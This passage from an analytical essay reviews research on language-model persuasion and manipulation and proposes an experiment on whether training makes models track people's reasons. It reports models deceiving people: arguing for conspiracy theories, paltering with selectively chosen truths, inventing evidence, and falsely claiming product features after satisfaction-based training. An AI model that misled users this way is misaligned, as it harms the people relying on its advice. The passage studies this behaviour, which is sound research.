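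People's own reasons are easier to identify in the quiz experiments in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Participants were taking an online quiz for a reward, so they had an obvious reason to choose the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade some of them to choose the right answer and others to choose a wrong one, and in both cases it was more persuasive than humans with a financial incentive. It raised people's scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones, though the size of the effect differed between the two.

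### What an accuracy rule changed

In the third study by Costello and colleagues, telling the model to use accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds but made little difference to the effect of arguing against one. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where the model was supposed to support a theory, it didn't. It often began by laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14 points.

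The accuracy rule governed only the method, like Carla's scruples about how she sold insurance, but in some conversations the rule changed which conclusion the model argued for. This is some evidence that restricting the method can make up for an aim that doesn't track reasons.

But even with the rule, when the model did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the effect it had in the second study, although few of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues suggest that it was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. It could pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them. The researchers also hadn't preregistered this study by publicly committing to a plan in advance, and they compared groups they had recruited separately.

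### Whether people notice

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide some evidence about how well people can judge what a model tells them in a short conversation. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared six models from four companies with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The models moved political opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the fundraisers did.

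The advantage again seems to have come from the quantity of information. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

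The tax lawyer would lose her incentive to give good advice if her clients couldn't tell it from bad, and people in these conversations seem to have been unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. So we should not expect training on their immediate reactions to make a model's claims much more accurate. Reactions collected later might work better, since people could have found out more in the meantime. But among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

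The final experiment illustrates why successful persuasion shouldn't be equated with manipulation. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more. The researchers had told the model to explain concretely what donations achieve. If its facts were right, it did much what Omar did when he showed Priya evidence that his charity's treatment worked. The size of the donations is not evidence that the model failed to track the donors' reasons.

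### An index of indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth directly. They begin from Frankfurt's idea that bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, and compare what a model claims with how confident it is. To measure its confidence, they ask it a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to each answer. Their Bullshit Index is:

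BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average confidence in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average confidence in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of its confidence across all the statements, and q is the share it claims are true. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. The model's claims depend closely on its confidence when the index is near 0 and hardly at all when it is near 1.

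Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about four features of a television. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Confidence that the television has it | Honest model claims | Eager model claims | Lying model claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | 0.9 | True | True | False |
| 4K picture | 0.7 | True | True | False |
| Voice control | 0.3 | False | False | True |
| 3D films | 0.1 | False | True | True |
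| **r** | | 0.95 | 0.37 | −0.95 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

For the eager model, μ₁ is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.567 and μ₀ is 0.3. The standard deviation σ is 0.316, and q is 0.75, so r = (0.267 / 0.316) × 0.433 = 0.37. The lying model has the same index as the honest one because its claims also depend on its confidence, but in reverse. The sign of r distinguishes them. If a model claimed that the television had all four features, the formula would give no value because μ₀ would be undefined. This is awkward, since such a model seems as indifferent as a model could be.

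Liang and colleagues applied the index to small Llama models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The training seems to have changed how the models reported the facts more than the information they held about them.

The index may also help with the belief version of the test, which doesn't clearly apply to a model without beliefs. We could ask instead whether the model would have made the same claim if its confidence had been low. The index doesn't settle whether that confidence is a belief.

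### What the shop chatbot said

Another result from the same work is closer to a test of tracking. In 1,200 shopping scenarios, a customer asked for a particular feature. Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each scenario and changed only what the model's information said about that feature. They then counted how often the model claimed that the product had it. For the larger of their two models, Llama-3-8b, the results were:

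| What the model's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training reduced the difference between the top and bottom rows from 76 percentage points to 30. The same calculation gave 85 points for Anna's pitches and 0 for Bruno's, so training moved the model much of the way from Anna's result towards Bruno's.

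This is the best evidence here about the aim, because the customer had said what she wanted and nobody had told the model to promote a particular product. It is still indirect, because the researchers counted claims about a feature, and a model could claim that a television has 3D and then recommend a different one. The training also rewarded satisfaction, which isn't quite the same as persuasion, although a shop that trained a model to make sales might well get a similar result.

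Even a perfect measure of indifference to truth wouldn't measure indifference to people's reasons. The man in Trust Me had that second kind of indifference but paid careful attention to the facts. A chatbot that answered every question about the televisions correctly but recommended the most expensive one to everybody could have an index close to 0. Conversely, a chatbot might recommend the right television to each customer but always add that other buyers love it, without knowing whether they do. Its recommendations would track people's reasons, but it would be indifferent to the truth of that remark.

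The index also doesn't capture paltering well, because a model that misleads people with statements it is confident about will score low. Liang and colleagues measured paltering separately and found that it became more harmful with training. On their measure of how well users' choices turned out, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, more than any other kind of misleading talk they studied.

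### Scoring the method separately from success

Some evaluations from 2026 look for manipulative methods whether or not they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a language model as a judge to search conversations about public policy for manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The judge found them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had explicitly steered the model being tested towards manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they hadn't. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning other groups was associated with more.

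This supports distinguishing manipulative action from successful manipulation, as Klenk does. A model that tries to frighten people into agreeing may be acting manipulatively even if the attempt puts them off. But a list of cues would miss Bruno, and it might flag someone who warns a friend about a real danger.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight ways of testing persuasion and finds that results mostly agree across tests of rational persuasion but not across tests of manipulation. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests but in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests that proved reliable. This is partly because some capable models refuse manipulative tasks, so a low score can reflect unwillingness as well as inability. The paper recommends reporting refusals separately.

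A model's refusal to argue for an assigned conclusion can be the most informative result for a tracking theorist. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, it did so in only 21 per cent of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. An evaluation that measured only movement towards the assigned conclusion would count this as weak persuasion, but the model's behaviour looks more like that of an adviser who won't recommend insurance the customer doesn't need.

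The model might instead be avoiding the whole subject, regardless of the evidence. Researchers could test this by asking it to argue for a conspiracy that really happened, such as the Watergate cover-up. If it did so readily, its choice of what to argue for would seem to depend on the evidence. But *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that models have no stable tendency to manipulate across settings, so tests on conspiracy theories may be a poor guide to how the same model sells insurance.

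### Who fails to track when the model follows instructions?

Most of these experiments are limited as evidence about tracking because the researchers told the model which side to argue for. Costello and colleagues chose the side at random, which is good experimental practice but guarantees that the choice can't depend on anyone's reasons. A model that argues for its assigned side is following instructions, so the failure to track may lie with whoever gave them, much as a barrister's choice of side depends on who hired her.

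The researchers weren't manipulators in the ordinary sense either, since they later told participants about the deception and had a model correct the false claims. After the correction, participants in the first two studies whom the model had talked into a theory believed it less than they had at the start. But someone who gave the same instruction in order to spread the theory would have no reason to reveal the deception or correct the claims.

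*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language about sponsored products 96 percentage points more often than about the alternatives. Models without that instruction described the two kinds of product in almost the same way, so the instruction seems to have caused the slant, at least in this case.

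A model that would promote any product on request is like Esther, who would have taken a bribe that nobody offered her. It may give perfectly good advice when nobody has asked it to promote anything. Its willingness is a reason to worry about who will use it, but it isn't evidence that the model manipulates the people it is now advising.

A model's instructions only partly determine how it persuades, even when they dictate the conclusion. In the fourth conspiracy study, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 had the same instructions to promote a theory, along with permission to invent evidence. Only 3.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 82 per cent of Grok 4's. Training alone also made the Llama model in the shop much less accurate, even though its prompt told it to help customers.

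*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is closer to what a tracking theorist needs. Its 1,035 participants asked models for practical advice, and the models had hidden incentives that were harmful in some conversations and prosocial in others. The study therefore varied whether the outcome was good for the target. But the models were still given their incentives, so we would also have to vary how developers trained the models.

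### An experiment that would separate them

Suppose researchers train two copies of the same model. They train the first to maximize purchases of an insurance policy, and the second to maximize purchases by customers who have good reason to buy, minus purchases by those who don't. During training, both copies get the same neutral instruction to help the customer decide. If the first copy were instructed to sell, it might learn only to obey sales instructions.

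The researchers then test each copy with the neutral instruction and with an instruction to sell. The test customers come in pairs whose files differ in one respect, such as whether the customer already has similar cover. For each combination of training and instruction, the researchers work out the difference between the copy's recommendation rates for customers with and without good reason to buy. Invented results might look like this:

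| Copy | Instruction | Difference if only the instruction matters | Difference if the training matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on purchases | Neutral | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Trained on purchases | Sell | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained on suitable purchases | Neutral | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Trained on suitable purchases | Sell | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The top row is the most important because nobody has told this copy to sell anything. If it recommends the policy almost regardless of need, an instruction to sell can't be the explanation. The bottom row tests the opposite possibility, that training can make a model keep tracking people's reasons when its operator would rather it didn't.

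Existing experiments have varied training and instructions separately. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training, with an instruction to help in both cases, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* compares different instructions. An experiment that varied both would show whether a bad instruction has a worse effect on a model that already has the wrong training.

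Recommendation rates concern only the aim, and researchers could measure them with simulated customers. They would need real people with something at stake to study the method and the response. They could give each participant £10, let her spend some of it on insurance against a loss whose probability they control, and let her keep the rest. They would then know whether she had good reason to buy. After she decided, they could tell her what the model had left out or got wrong and ask whether she wanted to change her mind. Many reversals would suggest that the method hadn't revealed participants' reasons. The share of people who bought without good reason would show how well the response tracked their reasons.

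A model could learn to look only for existing cover, just as Dennis would have ignored any reason that the regulator didn't check. To catch this, a few customers should mention reasons that never came up in training, such as plans to leave roofing in the spring. The researchers should also count refusals separately, since a copy that refused to discuss insurance at all would have a difference of 0, just like one that recommended the policy to everyone.

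They could also train another copy to maximize purchases of a rival policy, as we imagined Neil's firm changing which policy earned him commission. If this copy recommended the rival to the same customers the first copy had steered towards the original, the reward would explain both recommendations better than the customers' needs would. That result would bear directly on the explanatory version of the test.

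The experiment would show where the failure arises, but not who is to blame for it. If the copy trained on purchases scored 0.20 under the neutral instruction, its developer would still have chosen the reward. But an insurer who deployed it in good faith, with an honest instruction to help customers decide, would be recommending the policy to many people who had no use for it. Rewriting the instruction wouldn't be enough to fix that.
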